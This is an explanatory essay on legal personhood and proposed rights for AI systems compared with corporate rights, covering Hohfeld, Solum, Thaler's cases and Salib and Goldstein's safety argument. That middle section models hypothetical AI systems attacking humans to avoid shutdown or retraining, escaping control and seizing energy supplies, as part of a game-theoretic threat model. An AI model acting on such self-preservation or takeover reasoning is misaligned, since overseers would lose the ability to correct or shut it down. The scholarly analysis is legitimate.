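# New legal rights for AI systems and their interaction with the growth of corporate rights

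## What legal persons and legal rights are

Legal rights for AI systems are rights that the law would give to an AI system itself, rather than to the company that built it or the person who uses it. Lawyers have discussed the idea since at least 1992, when the American scholar Lawrence Solum published an article on legal personhood for artificial intelligences, but for most of that time it remained a thought experiment. *Beyond Personhood* (Baeyaert, 2025) compares the European Union, the United States and China and finds all three wary of such rights. They regulate the people and institutions behind AI systems and give the systems no formal personhood.

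Companies, by contrast, have held rights in their own name for centuries, and American courts have interpreted some constitutional rights as applying to them too. AI rights and corporate rights are connected because companies own most of the AI systems in commercial use, and because people who propose rights for AI systems usually cite companies as a precedent.

### Persons in law

A legal person is anyone or anything that the law treats as able to hold rights or duties in its own name. Adult humans, limited companies, universities and states are all legal persons. A legal person can own a house, sign a lease and sue a neighbour. A car can't do any of these things, and at present neither can a language model.

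The word "person" is misleading here because outside the law it often means a being that matters morally, or one that can act for moral reasons. The legal philosopher Visa Kurki distinguishes these meanings in *Legal Personhood* (2023), and history supports the distinction. A subsidiary that exists only to hold another company's shares is a legal person, though nobody thinks it has feelings. Enslaved people in the United States before the Civil War had human minds and human worth, but the law classed them as property. A court's ruling on whether an AI system is a legal person would therefore not be a finding about whether it is conscious.

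Lawmakers have granted legal personhood for two kinds of reasons, which *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman 2026) calls instrumental and inherent. Instrumental reasons are about how an entity's personhood benefits others. For example, trade is simpler when companies can make contracts. Inherent reasons are about what the entity itself deserves. Companies are legal persons for instrumental reasons, but people arguing about AI personhood use both kinds and often switch between them without saying so.

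John Finnis, a philosopher in the natural-law tradition, takes the minority position that law may not grant legal personhood as it pleases. He argues that courts should begin from a just account of who really is a person and read constitutions in its light. At the other extreme, David Gunkel and Jordan Wales hold that an AI system becomes a legal person as soon as some competent authority decides that it is one. Kurki replies that it is hard to see what a statute could mean if it made a particular sip of coffee a legal person. He thinks that a legal person must at least have interests, so that things can go well or badly for it. This dispute matters less in practice than one might expect, because Kurki accepts that statutes treating rivers as persons are valid law and questions only whether the river itself has become the person.

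### Natural and juristic persons

A natural person is a human being viewed as a holder of legal rights. The status begins at birth and ends at death, and modern human rights law forbids states from taking it away. A juristic person is a nonhuman legal person created by law. The standard example is a company.

Roman cities could already own property and make contracts in their own name, but the theory came later, from a practical problem in the medieval Church. Monks could not own property, yet monasteries had land and buildings, so canon lawyers needed to work out who owned them. In the thirteenth century, Pope Innocent IV answered that a monastery or similar body was a *persona ficta*, a fictional person. It could have its own assets, which it kept as monks came and went, but it could not be excommunicated, because that penalty made sense only for human beings. (Baeyaert traces the term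 *persona ficta* to Roman law itself, while Kurki credits the Romans with the practice and Innocent with the fiction.) So from early on, the fictional person had some of the attributes of a human being but not others.

Business companies arrived much later. The English East India Company dates from 1600 and its Dutch counterpart from 1602, and both had shareholders who pooled their capital. Historians dispute whether those shareholders had limited liability, the rule that a company's owners can lose no more than they put in, however much the company owes. Some say they did, while others say the rule emerged in the 1850s or even the 1930s. In any case, personhood and limited liability are separate, and a legislature can grant one without the other.

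The modern company also shows that a legal person need not correspond to a group of people. In Kurki's example, a vet called Mary sets up a one-person company, Mary Inc., to protect her savings from her business debts. She still runs one surgery, but she can now own things and owe money under two names. Kurki calls each of these a legal platform, a named bundle of rights and duties that attaches to someone. The platform "Mary" stays with her for life, but she can sell "Mary Inc.", and its contracts and debts go with it to the new owner.

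### Claims, powers and immunities

The word "right" is used loosely, so careful lawyers still use the distinctions that the American jurist Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld drew in 1913. Legal Theory Lexicon's *Hohfeld* (2004), an introduction for law students, credits him with showing how many different things the word covers.

A claim is a right that someone else do something or refrain from it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, an employee has a claim to her wages because her employer has a duty to her to pay them. Without such a duty, there is no claim. Jane, for example, has only a liberty to look from her window into her neighbour's garden, because he may block her view with a tall fence.

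A power is an ability to change people's rights and duties. For example, a tenant who gives proper notice ends the lease and the duty to pay further rent, even if the landlord does not agree.

An immunity is protection from somebody else's power. If a thief sells a stolen bicycle, the original owner generally still owns it under English and American law, even if the buyer paid in good faith. The thief had no power to transfer ownership, so the owner had an immunity against losing it through the sale.

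Theorists disagree about what it takes to hold a claim. On the will theory, the holder is whoever controls the duty. If Maria owes Ali money, Ali has a claim because he can demand payment or let her off. On the interest theory, he has it because being paid is normally good for him. Strict will theorists have trouble explaining how a newborn baby has rights at all, since it cannot demand anything, whereas the interest theory easily accounts for the rights of babies and animals. An AI system might qualify more easily under the will theory, because software can send a demand for payment even if no one can yet show that payment is good for it.

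### Personhood as a bundle

Until recently, almost all jurists explained legal personhood in terms of rights and duties. On one common version, a legal person is anything that holds a right or a duty; on another, it must hold both. A New York appeals court applied the stricter version in 2014, when it refused to free a chimpanzee partly because chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties. Taken literally, that test would also exclude infants. Laws against cruelty arguably give animals some rights already, which would make a farm pig a legal person under the looser version, though few lawyers would call it one.

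Kurki instead treats legal personhood as a bundle of separate parts. The passive parts require no action from the holder. They include protection of life and bodily integrity, the capacity to own property, freedom from being owned, and the possibility of a lawsuit in one's name. The active parts include making one's own contracts and answering for one's own wrongs. The usual legal persons have most of these parts, but no single part is essential, and the boundary of personhood is blurred. Folková (2024) calls this a cluster concept in *Beyond Dualism(s)*. The older view is simpler, as Kurki concedes, and draws a firmer line, but his view better explains the legal status of people and things that acquired it piece by piece.

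Children are the clearest example of legal persons who have rights before they can act for themselves or be held responsible. A newborn can inherit a house and can sue, through a guardian, someone who injures her, but she cannot sign a contract or owe anyone damages. Children gain these active parts of legal personhood gradually. Under Finland's law on religious freedom, parents decide a young child's religious affiliation. From age twelve, it cannot be changed without the child's written consent. At fifteen, she can join or leave a religious community herself with her custodians' written consent, and as an adult she needs no one's consent.

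A company has different rights and duties from an infant. It can own property, make contracts, sue, and be liable for wrongs, though always through people who act for it. It has no body, so it has no use for rights against physical harm. Investors can also buy and sell a company, which the law forbids for infants.

A 2017 statute made New Zealand's Whanganui River a legal person as part of a settlement with Māori. The Act calls the river Te Awa Tupua and describes it as "an indivisible and living whole" from the mountains to the sea. The river can hold rights, including property rights, but it cannot decide how to use them, so human representatives must act in its name. In this it resembles a newborn more than a company, which makes decisions through its own directors. Someone who does not share the Act's view of nature might say that New Zealand has in effect created a juristic person to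 look after a river, though the practical results could be much the same either way.

Calling something a legal person therefore settles fairly little. A lawyer can infer much more about an entity's rights from knowing that it is a limited company, a category company law defines in detail, than from knowing only that it is "a person". Scherer (2016), in *If AI Systems Can Be "Persons," What Rights Should They Have?*, found only one fixed minimum, the capacity to sue and be sued, and thought that legislators could decide on every other right individually. Even that minimum is awkward as a test for new kinds of entity. Martin, in *Three Prong Bundle Theory*, an unreviewed paper, relays law professor Nadia Banteka's complaint that courts reason in a circle when they infer that an entity is a person from its ability to sue, which it has only if it is a person.

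Some writers on AI have taken up the bundle idea. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) proposes that different authorities could give AI systems different sets of rights and responsibilities, none of which would imply equality with human beings.

### Rights that a statute can remove, and rights that it cannot

How durable a right is depends on its source. Private-law rights are rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. A company has these rights because a statute grants them, and the legislature can amend or repeal that statute.

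Constitutional rights bind the legislature itself. In Hohfeld's terms, they are largely immunities against lawmakers' power. If a city council forbade residents to criticise the mayor, American courts would refuse to enforce the ban, however large the majority behind it. Removing such a right takes either a constitutional amendment or a court willing to abandon its earlier interpretation. In the United States, an amendment normally needs the approval of two thirds of each house of Congress and then three quarters of the states. The Supreme Court abandoned an earlier interpretation in June 2022, when it overturned *Roe v. Wade* and allowed state legislatures to restrict abortion again.

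Juristic persons do not automatically hold both kinds of rights. Kurki considers constitutional personhood for business companies a mostly American doctrine and notes that European human rights law does not typically extend such rights to them. One exception is the First Protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the possessions of "every natural or legal person". But a European company can own property, make contracts and sue without anyone first deciding whether it has a fundamental right to do so, and a legislature could in principle put an AI system in the same position.

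A property right created by statute may gain constitutional protection. The US Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property, and courts apply that rule to companies. A legislature that allowed AI systems to own property and later regretted it could stop them from acquiring more. Whether it could take what they already had without compensation would depend on whether courts counted them as owners under the Constitution, which no statute could settle.

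### How an AI system could come under legal protection

An AI system might benefit from legal rights in three ways, and only one of them requires that the system hold any.

An AI system's output can be protected as the speech of the company behind it. Suppose a state forbids chatbots to give a certain kind of answer, and a chatbot's company sues, arguing that the answers are the company's own speech. If the company wins, the state cannot enforce the ban against the chatbot. The right still belongs to the company, which remains free to rewrite or delete the chatbot. Scherer noted in 2016 that this is odd, because a company cannot literally speak, while an AI system can speak or at least simulate speech.

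An AI system could also run a company that holds the rights. *Human Indignity* (2018) points to work by the legal scholars Shawn Bayern and Lynn LoPucki on putting software in charge of an American limited liability company. This might need no new statute or favourable court ruling, which could be an attraction or a danger. The company would own the bank account and sign the contracts, and the AI system would exercise the company's powers. Kurki remarks that if such control were complete and irrevocable, one might say that the company's personhood had become the AI system's own.

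Lastly, the law could create AI-specific rights, which would belong to the system itself and not to its owner, its user or any company. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) describes AI-related entities that could contract, own property and appear in court, with lawmakers choosing which rights to include. Lawmakers could also grant a right only in part. For instance, a statute might let an AI system make contracts but allow a human supervisor to cancel them. Chesterman thinks that most legal systems could grant AI legal personality today, but that none has to and none should. The best-known supposed example, Saudi Arabia's grant of citizenship to the robot Sophia in 2017, has no clear legal consequences, and Kurki dismisses it as a marketing stunt.

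In practice, these arrangements differ in who could give up the protection. A company can stop defending its chatbot's answers, and whoever controls an AI-run company can wind it up, but an AI system's maker could not waive a right that belonged to the system itself.

The feedback claim is that these forms of protection reinforce one another. On this account, rights that companies already hold begin to protect AI systems, and those systems later gain protections of their own. The new protections give more power to the companies that own or use the systems, which makes both companies and AI systems more likely to gain further protections.

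## Which rights have been proposed for AI systems themselves

The feedback claim depends on AI systems eventually acquiring protections of their own. Scholars have proposed several, from the right to own money to freedom from slavery, but they disagree about the purpose of these rights. Some would grant rights so that an AI system could do a useful job for people. Others think that a future system might deserve rights, or that rights would make it easier for people to live with a dangerous system.

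### What makes a right AI-specific

An AI-specific right belongs to the AI system itself. An exact description of such a right also includes what the system may do or demand, who can enforce the right, and who can withdraw it.

Suppose a legislature forbids companies to delete a retired AI model without a permit. If only a regulator can prosecute, and the fine goes to the treasury, the statute puts a duty on companies for the model's sake but gives the model no claim to enforce. If the statute also lets a guardian sue in the model's name, and a court can order the company to restore the model, the model holds a claim against deletion. The guardian enforces that claim, the company cannot waive it, and the legislature can repeal it unless a constitution prevents the repeal.

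Animal law mostly relies on duties that only people can enforce. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* finds that the law everywhere treats animals as objects, even where anti-cruelty statutes exist for their benefit. An interest theorist might still call those protections rights. The narrower definition is more useful here, because a duty that only officials can enforce gives little protection when they lose interest in it.

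Owners' rights can also protect an AI system, more or less as a side effect. If a vandal wrecks a company's servers, the company can sue and keep the compensation, or it can choose not to sue.

A promise to an AI system currently has no legal force. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* describes a pilot project in which the researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish offered financial incentives to Claude, a model from the AI company Anthropic, and gave money to a charity Claude chose. Claude had no legal claim to that money, so if the researchers had kept it, no court would have heard a complaint in Claude's name.

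### Solum's two thought experiments

Lawrence Solum built his 1992 article around two imagined cases. In one, an AI system gradually becomes a trustee, someone who manages property for another person's benefit. At first a human trustee consults a program about investments. Later the human approves whatever the program recommends and does little else. Eventually someone setting up a trust wants to name the program alone, since a human trustee costs money and might steal.

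A trustee who mismanages the fund must repay the loss, but a program has no money of its own. Solum thought insurance could deal with this. He took the worry about judgment more seriously. No trust deed foresees everything, so a trustee sometimes has to depart from its terms or decide whether a lawsuit is worth bringing. A program that followed the deed to the letter would fail the beneficiary in those cases. The dispute is therefore about whether a program is competent to serve as trustee, and the answer could differ between a routine pension fund and a family trust that requires many difficult choices.

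A right created specifically for AI systems need not benefit them. An AI trustee, for example, would legally own the trust fund and could sue to protect it, but all the benefit would go to someone else. In this case, nobody needs to know whether the program is conscious.

In Solum's other case, an AI system claims constitutional rights for its own sake, arguing that it is a person and that the US Constitution's ban on slavery therefore forbids anyone to own it. Opponents might answer that it is not human, that it lacks something essential such as a soul, consciousness or free will, or that people made it and so may own it. Solum thought none of these answers settled the matter in advance. Parents, for instance, make children without owning them. He wanted the question of consciousness decided on evidence. If a system behaved like a person in everyday life, and cognitive science found that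 the processes behind its behaviour resembled those of a human mind, he thought there would be good reason to treat it as a person.

Fluent conversation alone does not meet that condition. Chesterman recalls Eliza, a 1960s program that played a therapist by rephrasing what people typed. Many users believed that it understood them, even after they learned how it worked. He borrows Neil Richards and William Smart's phrase "android fallacy" for the temptation to see a moral agent in any machine that behaves socially. A modern language model learns from vast amounts of human writing, including writing about freedom and dignity, so it could produce a moving plea for its own rights whether or not it could benefit from them.

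### Rights as a bargain for human safety

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Virginia Law Review, 2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein ask which rights for AI systems would make a catastrophic conflict with humans less likely. They look only at how AI systems behave and set aside the question of what the systems deserve. Philosophers disagree about whether consciousness is enough for moral standing or whether a being must also feel pleasure and pain, and scientists disagree about what produces consciousness. A grant of rights that depended on settling both questions could easily go wrong.

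Salib and Goldstein focus on AI systems whose goals differ at least partly from those of the people around them, that can anticipate what those people will do, and that have what they call moderate power. Humans can reliably control a low-power system whatever its goals, and Salib and Goldstein classed the systems available at the time of writing as low-power. A high-power system could reliably overpower humanity. A moderate-power system could win or lose a conflict, so incentives might affect what it does.

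Under present law an AI system is property, and its owner has good reason to get rid of it if its goals differ from the owner's. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a system whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 percent, when the owner would rather run a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 percent. Software companies retire faulty versions all the time, and the police and the courts would take the owner's side if a system resisted. The system cannot achieve its goals if somebody switches it off or retrains it, so it has reason to attack anyone who might help its owner do so. Both sides also have reason to attack with full force, since an opponent who survives may retaliate.

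The article models this as a game between two players, humans and AI systems. Each can either attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own projects. In the table, the first number in each pair is the AI systems' payoff and the second is the humans'.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI systems attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
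| **AI systems ignore** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI systems get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore them, the AI systems get 5,000 by attacking and only 3,000 by ignoring humans too. Humans face the same choice. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get a total of 2,000, although peace would have given them 6,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

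The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. That order depends on some assumptions: a successful attacker gains the loser's resources, fighting destroys part of what both sides want, attacking is better than waiting to be attacked, and a war both sides start does more damage than a one-sided attack. Salib and Goldstein concede that other payoffs would produce a different game. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to fix.

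Threats of punishment would not help, because a system that already expects destruction has nothing further to lose. They argue that a right against deletion or reprogramming would not help on its own either. Suppose the law bars owners from deleting or reprogramming their AI systems but lets them work the systems as hard as they like. The AI systems get 1,500 if they obey, and humans get 3,500. The AI systems do better than the 1,000 they would get from war, and humans do better than the 3,000 they would get from peaceful coexistence, so the arrangement holds. But it holds only because the original payoff for a one-sided attack was as large as 5,000. If that payoff had been 3,999, humans would have had to give the AI systems more than 1,000 to keep them obedient while keeping more than 3,000 for themselves, which is impossible. Worse, every improvement in the AI systems' position leaves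 humans with less, so the AI systems would have reason to expect humans to break the promise, particularly if humans feared that the systems would soon be stronger.

#### How contracts change the payoffs

Unlike a concession, trade benefits both sides. In the article's example, a seller has goods worth 1 to her and 6 to a buyer. If the buyer pays 3, each ends up with 3. Without a court to enforce the deal, each does better by cheating, so neither trades. Once the victim of a breach can sue for damages, both prefer to keep the deal.

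Humans and AI systems could not just sign a peace treaty on these terms, because if one side broke it and won, no court would remain to hear the case. But they could make small bargains that ordinary courts can enforce. An AI system might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to spend on its own goals, and the two sides could then repeat the exchange. If each side gains 3 each time, it has earned 5,001 after 1,667 exchanges, slightly more than the 5,000 it could have won by a surprise attack, so a party that expects trade to continue that long has no reason to start a war.

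Contract rights depend on other rights. If an AI system could not own property, its owner could confiscate whatever it earned. The system would also need tort rights, which let the victim of a wrongful injury sue for compensation, because otherwise people could threaten to destroy it during negotiations. All of these rights require fair access to the courts. Salib and Goldstein point out that companies, which also pursue goals of their own, hold the same rights almost everywhere.

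The article argues against giving AI systems several rights that humans have. A right to self-improvement could make an AI system much stronger very quickly, and humans who saw this coming might attack first. A right to privacy would let a system develop new abilities in secret, and rivals who misjudge each other's strength find it harder to compromise. A right to reproduce could let AI systems outnumber people many times over. The article takes no firm position on voting and other political rights, but it notes that immigrants and foreign companies often have secure contracts and property without being able to vote, since a government that taxed them into ruin would lose the benefits of their trade.

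#### Where the model is weak

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less than earlier ones, and say that including it would generally only mean more rounds of trade. That holds only for very patient players. If each round counts for a fraction *d* of the one before, endless trade at 3 per round is worth 3/(1 − *d*) in total. This exceeds the 5,000 from a successful surprise attack only when *d* is above 0.9994. At 0.999, endless trade is worth only 3,000. Any risk that the arrangement will collapse in the next round has the same effect as impatience. Larger gains from trade would lower the threshold, and at 30 per round *d* need only exceed 0.994.

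The model also fixes an attacker's total at 5,000 no matter when it attacks, as if its earlier profits disappeared. An AI system that traded for years and then attacked would presumably still have what it had bought, and some of that might help it win. Salib and Goldstein recognise a related danger, that a moderate-power system could use its income to become a high-power one with nothing to fear or gain from humans. They would therefore attach duties to the rights, such as bans on buying weapons and on self-improvement without human oversight. Penalties would depend on how much a breach helped the system escape control, since the breach itself might harm nobody.

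Trade will keep the peace only while humans have something to sell. The article relies on comparative advantage, the principle that you can gain by hiring someone who is worse at a job than you are. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but that time is worth $500 to her, so she saves money by paying an accountant $300. Likewise, an AI system short of computer chips might hire humans to look after its servers even if it could do the work better itself. This depends on which resource is scarce. Humans can live without advanced chips but not without energy, and an AI system short of energy would do better to take the power supply and let people starve, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge.

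Even when every condition holds, the repeated game has two stable outcomes, mutual trade and mutual attack, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do. Legal rights would then be valuable partly because they show AI systems what humans intend. The article therefore favours granting rights early, as soon as a system can use them to its own benefit and while humans could still exploit it at no risk to themselves. Some evidence from human societies indicates that trade discourages violence. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But none of the people in these studies could copy themselves or expect to become vastly stronger than their trading partners, so the findings support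 the general mechanism much better than its extension to AI systems.

### Company-style personhood or legal identity

Salib and Goldstein respond to the worry that an early grant of rights would be hard to undo by arguing that people would unite to withdraw the rights if AI systems did something terrible. But the easier a right is to withdraw, the less it reassures its holder. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* raises the same difficulty when it distinguishes two forms of legal personhood and suggests that AI systems would want the more durable one if they had a choice.

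Fictional personhood, the kind that companies have, is the less durable form. A court may dissolve a company that exists only to evade tax, or "pierce the corporate veil" by disregarding the company and holding the people behind it liable. The other form is legal identity, by which a state recognises someone who already exists, usually through registration at birth. It gives access to basic rights such as life, due process, freedom of conscience and freedom from slavery, which are much harder to take away.

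The article argues tentatively that legal identity is preferable, but only for a small class of hypothetical systems with suitably human-like abilities. The chatbots of 2025 would remain objects. The argument does not depend on whether machines can feel. It predicts that people will want to marry companion robots, leave them money or set them free, and that courts will contradict themselves if they try to handle such cases while treating the robots as property.

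*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* argues that fictional personhood would not solve that problem, because the new legal person would be separate from the robot. Mary, the vet with a one-person company, can run it because she is herself a legal person, but a robot with a company in its name would still be an object with no legal power to direct it. The company would also lack rights that matter only to natural persons, such as the right to liberty, and no procedure could later turn it into a natural person.

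These points are sound, but they do not show that the law must recognise the robot. A legislature could avoid contradiction by declaring that nobody can marry a machine and that a gift to a robot goes to its owner. Many people might find such rules cruel or outdated, but their objection would be about what robots deserve, which is the question the article's argument is meant to avoid. The article also accepts that states might have to limit even the basic rights of AI systems to protect humanity, and suggests that this would probably require a widely supported treaty. If so, the rights it proposes for AI systems would be less secure than those of human beings.

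Salib and Goldstein's proposal fits neither form neatly. The rights would belong to the AI system itself, as legal identity does, but they are chosen for human benefit and would depend on good behaviour. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* predicts that hybrids will fail. Its main example is American slavery, under which the law treated people as persons for some purposes and as property for others. That example is weaker evidence than it seems, because slavery was intolerable for what it did to human beings, and more consistent legal categories would not have made it any better.

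### Whether a new person is needed

Chesterman rejects the comparison with companies that many of these proposals rely on. A company is a group of people to whom its decisions can usually be traced, but an AI system is an artefact, and even its makers may be unable to explain what it did. If the law made a self-driving car a person, the manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which owns nothing. Company law already has trouble with owners who use limited liability to avoid responsibility, and he thinks AI personhood would let engineers and developers avoid it in a similar way.

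Chesterman adds that AI systems can take part in commerce without becoming persons. Programs already place trades and conclude contracts for people. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law for the states, makes such contracts valid and treats the program as a tool of whoever uses it. The user is bound even if the program makes a mistake. Chesterman would rather require traceable code, impose strict duties of oversight and make companies set aside money for harm their systems might do. If a separate legal entity were useful, he thinks an ordinary company could fill the role under the ordinary rules.

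This convincingly answers the commercial case for personhood. Businesses can already have software buy and sell for them, and most people who wanted an AI system to manage a trust could have that too, as long as a human or a bank remained the trustee. The worry about liability is also real, but a careful statute could address it. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* notes that employers are often liable for what their employees do, even though employees are legal persons. A manufacturer could likewise remain liable for a robot that was a legal person.

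Chesterman's objection has less force against Salib and Goldstein, because their argument works only if an AI system can keep what it earns, and existing law gives the proceeds of its bargains to its owner. Chesterman mentions that some writers have offered the Roman *peculium* as a middle way. This was a fund with which a slave could trade although he was not a legal person. But the master still owned the fund and could take it back. An AI system with a *peculium* would face the same risk, so it would have little more reason to trust its owner than it would without one.

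### One model, thousands of copies

All of these proposals assume that someone can identify the AI system that holds the right. A human being has one body in one place, and a company has an entry in a register. A language model is a file of numbers called weights, which its operator can load onto any number of machines. Thousands of copies may run at once, each talking to a different customer. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* points out that even one running copy may use servers in several countries. Developers also update their models constantly, and there is no agreed test for whether an update changes the existing system or replaces it with a new one.

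Suppose one copy of an AI system agrees to design a vaccine in exchange for 1,000 hours of computing time, and delivers the design. If the operator then closes that copy and starts another, who owns the hours?

If each running copy is a separate right-holder, the hours belonged to a copy that no longer exists and left no heirs. The operator could extinguish a right by ending a session and create a new right-holder by opening one. A ban on closing copies would protect existing right-holders, but then anyone who opened a chat window would create an entity with a legal claim to keep running.

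If the weights are the legal holder of the rights, every copy, including a new one, shares one account. Any copy could spend the hours or commit the others to a bad deal. If a thief ran the stolen weights abroad, that copy would have as good a claim as any other. The next update to the weights might end the holder's existence.

In practice a registered entity would work better. A statute could create an entry for "the system", state which copies may sign for it and provide that it survives updates. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* recognises this as the great practical advantage of fictional personhood, because lawmakers can decide by statute questions that philosophers have not settled. But the entity, not the AI system, would then hold the right. Someone must also choose which copies act for the entity. If the developer chooses, it keeps much of the control that an AI-specific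 right should take away.

Copies also complicate the safety argument. Salib and Goldstein do not try to resolve how to count AI systems, but they suggest that copies with identical goals that can coordinate would in effect be a single decision-maker, which fits their two-player game. Yet copies that share weights can still compete. If each wants computing time for itself, their goals are alike but conflict. Salib and Goldstein accept that easy coordination among many copies could also undo the incentives for peace, which is one of their reasons for denying AI systems a right to reproduce.

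Enforcement raises the same problem. If one copy of an AI system broke a contract and a court fined that copy alone, the fine would deter the others only if they shared the loss. Fining every copy would punish thousands that had no part in the contract. A statute could adopt either rule, but it would have to define the rights holder before anyone could enforce a right in its name.

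## Whether courts could create AI rights

A statute could specify which copies of an AI system hold a right, but a lawsuit may come first. Anyone could already file a claim in an AI system's name, and a judge would have to respond to it. The judge could interpret "person" in an existing law to include the system, recognise that it has a constitutional right, or extend a remedy that judges developed, such as habeas corpus, the procedure for challenging unlawful detention.

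The closest American cases are about software that made a picture and captive animals. The nonhuman side lost every case, though some of the courts' reasons would not apply to an AI system.

### Who may sue

A claimant first needs capacity to sue, meaning that the law allows it to be a party to a case. In American federal courts, a company's capacity depends on the law under which it was formed, and an adult's usually depends on the law of the place where she lives. Neither rule fits an AI system, which has no founding statute or home. A child can sue through a "next friend", an adult who acts for her, and a human volunteer might offer to do the same for an AI system. But courts want some sign that a next friend has a real connection to the claimant, and the people who know an AI system best usually work for the company it would be suing.

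The claimant also needs standing. Federal courts hear only claimants who have suffered a real injury that the defendant caused and that a court could put right. In *Naruto v. Slater*, an animal-rights group sued for copyright infringement in the name of Naruto, a crested macaque who had taken photographs of himself with the photographer David Slater's camera. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, accepted that the Constitution does not bar an animal from suing, because it considered itself bound by an earlier decision about whales and dolphins. Naruto lost because the Copyright Act does not authorise animals to sue. One of the three judges agreed that the case had to end but would have held that the court had no jurisdiction to hear it.

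An AI system would have more trouble than Naruto showing an injury. Naruto's lawyers claimed that he had lost money from the photographs, but an AI system could not lose money unless it already had the right to own property. Its lawyers could instead argue that deletion or retraining harms it. The judge would then have to decide whether anything can be good or bad for software, the question Salib and Goldstein designed their proposal to avoid. State courts set their own rules on standing, and some are looser than the federal rules.

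### Thaler's machines

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, spent years testing whether existing statutes could apply to an AI system. He applied for patents on two inventions, naming his system DABUS as the sole inventor of both. The US patent office refused the applications, and he lost again in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) at the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases.

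The Patent Act calls an inventor an "individual". According to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2022), the court contrasted this word with "person", which can include a company, and took "individual" to mean a human being. The legal news site Law & Crime noted that companies and governments cannot be inventors either. The word that ruled out DABUS therefore excludes every juristic person, and the decision does not settle whether an AI system could qualify under a statute that said "person".

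The Dictionary Act, which defines common terms in federal statutes, provides that "person" includes corporations, associations, partnerships and several similar bodies as well as individuals. The word "includes" need not make the list exhaustive, so a determined judge could add AI systems. But courts usually extend an open-ended list only to things similar to those listed, and everything on this list is either a human being or a body that human beings form.

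The court gave fuller reasons in Thaler's copyright case. In 2019 he tried to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, naming another of his systems, the Creativity Machine, as its author and himself as its owner. The Copyright Office refused, and three judges of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). The Copyright Act does not define "author", so Judge Patricia Millett looked at how the rest of the statute uses the word. Under the Act, a copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and some rights pass to a widow, widower or children. The Act also refers to authors' nationalities, signatures and intentions. Wherever it mentions machines, it treats them as tools.

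Millett also wrote that an entity unable to own property cannot be an author, because a copyright belongs to the author as soon as the work exists. On that argument alone, an AI system would be refused a right because it lacks rights. But she acknowledged that married women in the nineteenth century could be authors even though the law forbade them to own copyrights, and she did not treat any single provision as decisive. She concluded that the Act as a whole makes sense only if authors are human.

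Thaler replied that companies can be authors. The Copyright Act allows an employer to be "considered the author" of work that an employee creates. Judge Millett answered that the word "considered" matters because a human being creates the work and the law then transfers the author's rights to the employer. Thaler's application named no human author for the Creativity Machine's work. He could not argue in court that he was the author himself, because he had not made that argument to the Copyright Office.

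The full D.C. Circuit refused to rehear the case in May 2025, and none of its judges asked for a vote. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined without comment to take it (Bomboy 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). It had already turned away the patent case in 2023. A refusal to hear an appeal ends the case but does not endorse the lower court's reasoning. *The Final Word* (Schneider 2026) therefore described Thaler's efforts as over "at least for now".

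If Thaler had won, he would have owned the copyright, and the Creativity Machine would have gained the status of author but no AI-specific right. Similarly, in 2021 a single Australian judge held that DABUS could be an "inventor" under the Australian patent statute, but that a nonhuman inventor could not hold the patent. Five appeal judges unanimously reversed his decision the next year. South Africa has granted patents that list DABUS as the inventor, but Law & Crime reports that this did not persuade the Federal Circuit, because the South African patent office was not interpreting the American statute.

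One of Millett's arguments could weaken as AI systems change. Copyright exists to encourage people to create, and she pointed out that the Creativity Machine does not respond to economic incentives. The systems Salib and Goldstein have in mind would respond to them. Millett acknowledged that people might one day build such machines, and gave the android Data from *Star Trek* as an example, but she thought Congress and the Copyright Office should deal with them.

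### Constitutional rights

The US Constitution forbids the government to take a person's life, liberty or property without due process, but it does not define "person", so no statutory definition would prevent a court from counting an AI system as one. Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, argued in 2024 that judges will have to face the question of AI's legal status. *AI as Legal Persons*, by Novelli, Floridi and Sartor, reports that she saw the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment as one possible basis for protection. The clause forbids states to deny any person the equal protection of the laws, and courts have used it to extend rights to groups that the law had excluded.

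That clause would give an AI system little help against its owner, because it binds state governments and not private companies. A model's lawyers might invoke it if a state ordered the model's deletion, but they could not if the developer deleted the model to save money.

The Thirteenth Amendment, the ban on slavery that Solum used in his second thought experiment, does apply to private owners. But in 2012 a federal court in California dismissed a claim that SeaWorld was holding five orcas in slavery, because it read the amendment as protecting only human beings. Free speech cases have not established rights for AI systems either. In the Florida lawsuit over the chatbot app Character.AI, for example, the parties disputed the speech rights of the company and its users, not the chatbot's.

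A judge who wanted to recognise a constitutional right for an AI system would thus have to interpret an undefined word, with no precedent for applying it to anything other than a human being or a group of human beings. The judge would also know that the legislature could not correct a mistake with an ordinary statute.

### Chimpanzees and an elephant

Habeas corpus depends less on statutory wording, because English judges developed it over centuries and New York's courts still decide how far it extends. The courts also hold that the state legislature cannot abolish or weaken it. If a New York court extended habeas corpus to AI systems, even a statute declaring that AI systems are not legal persons might not clearly override the ruling.

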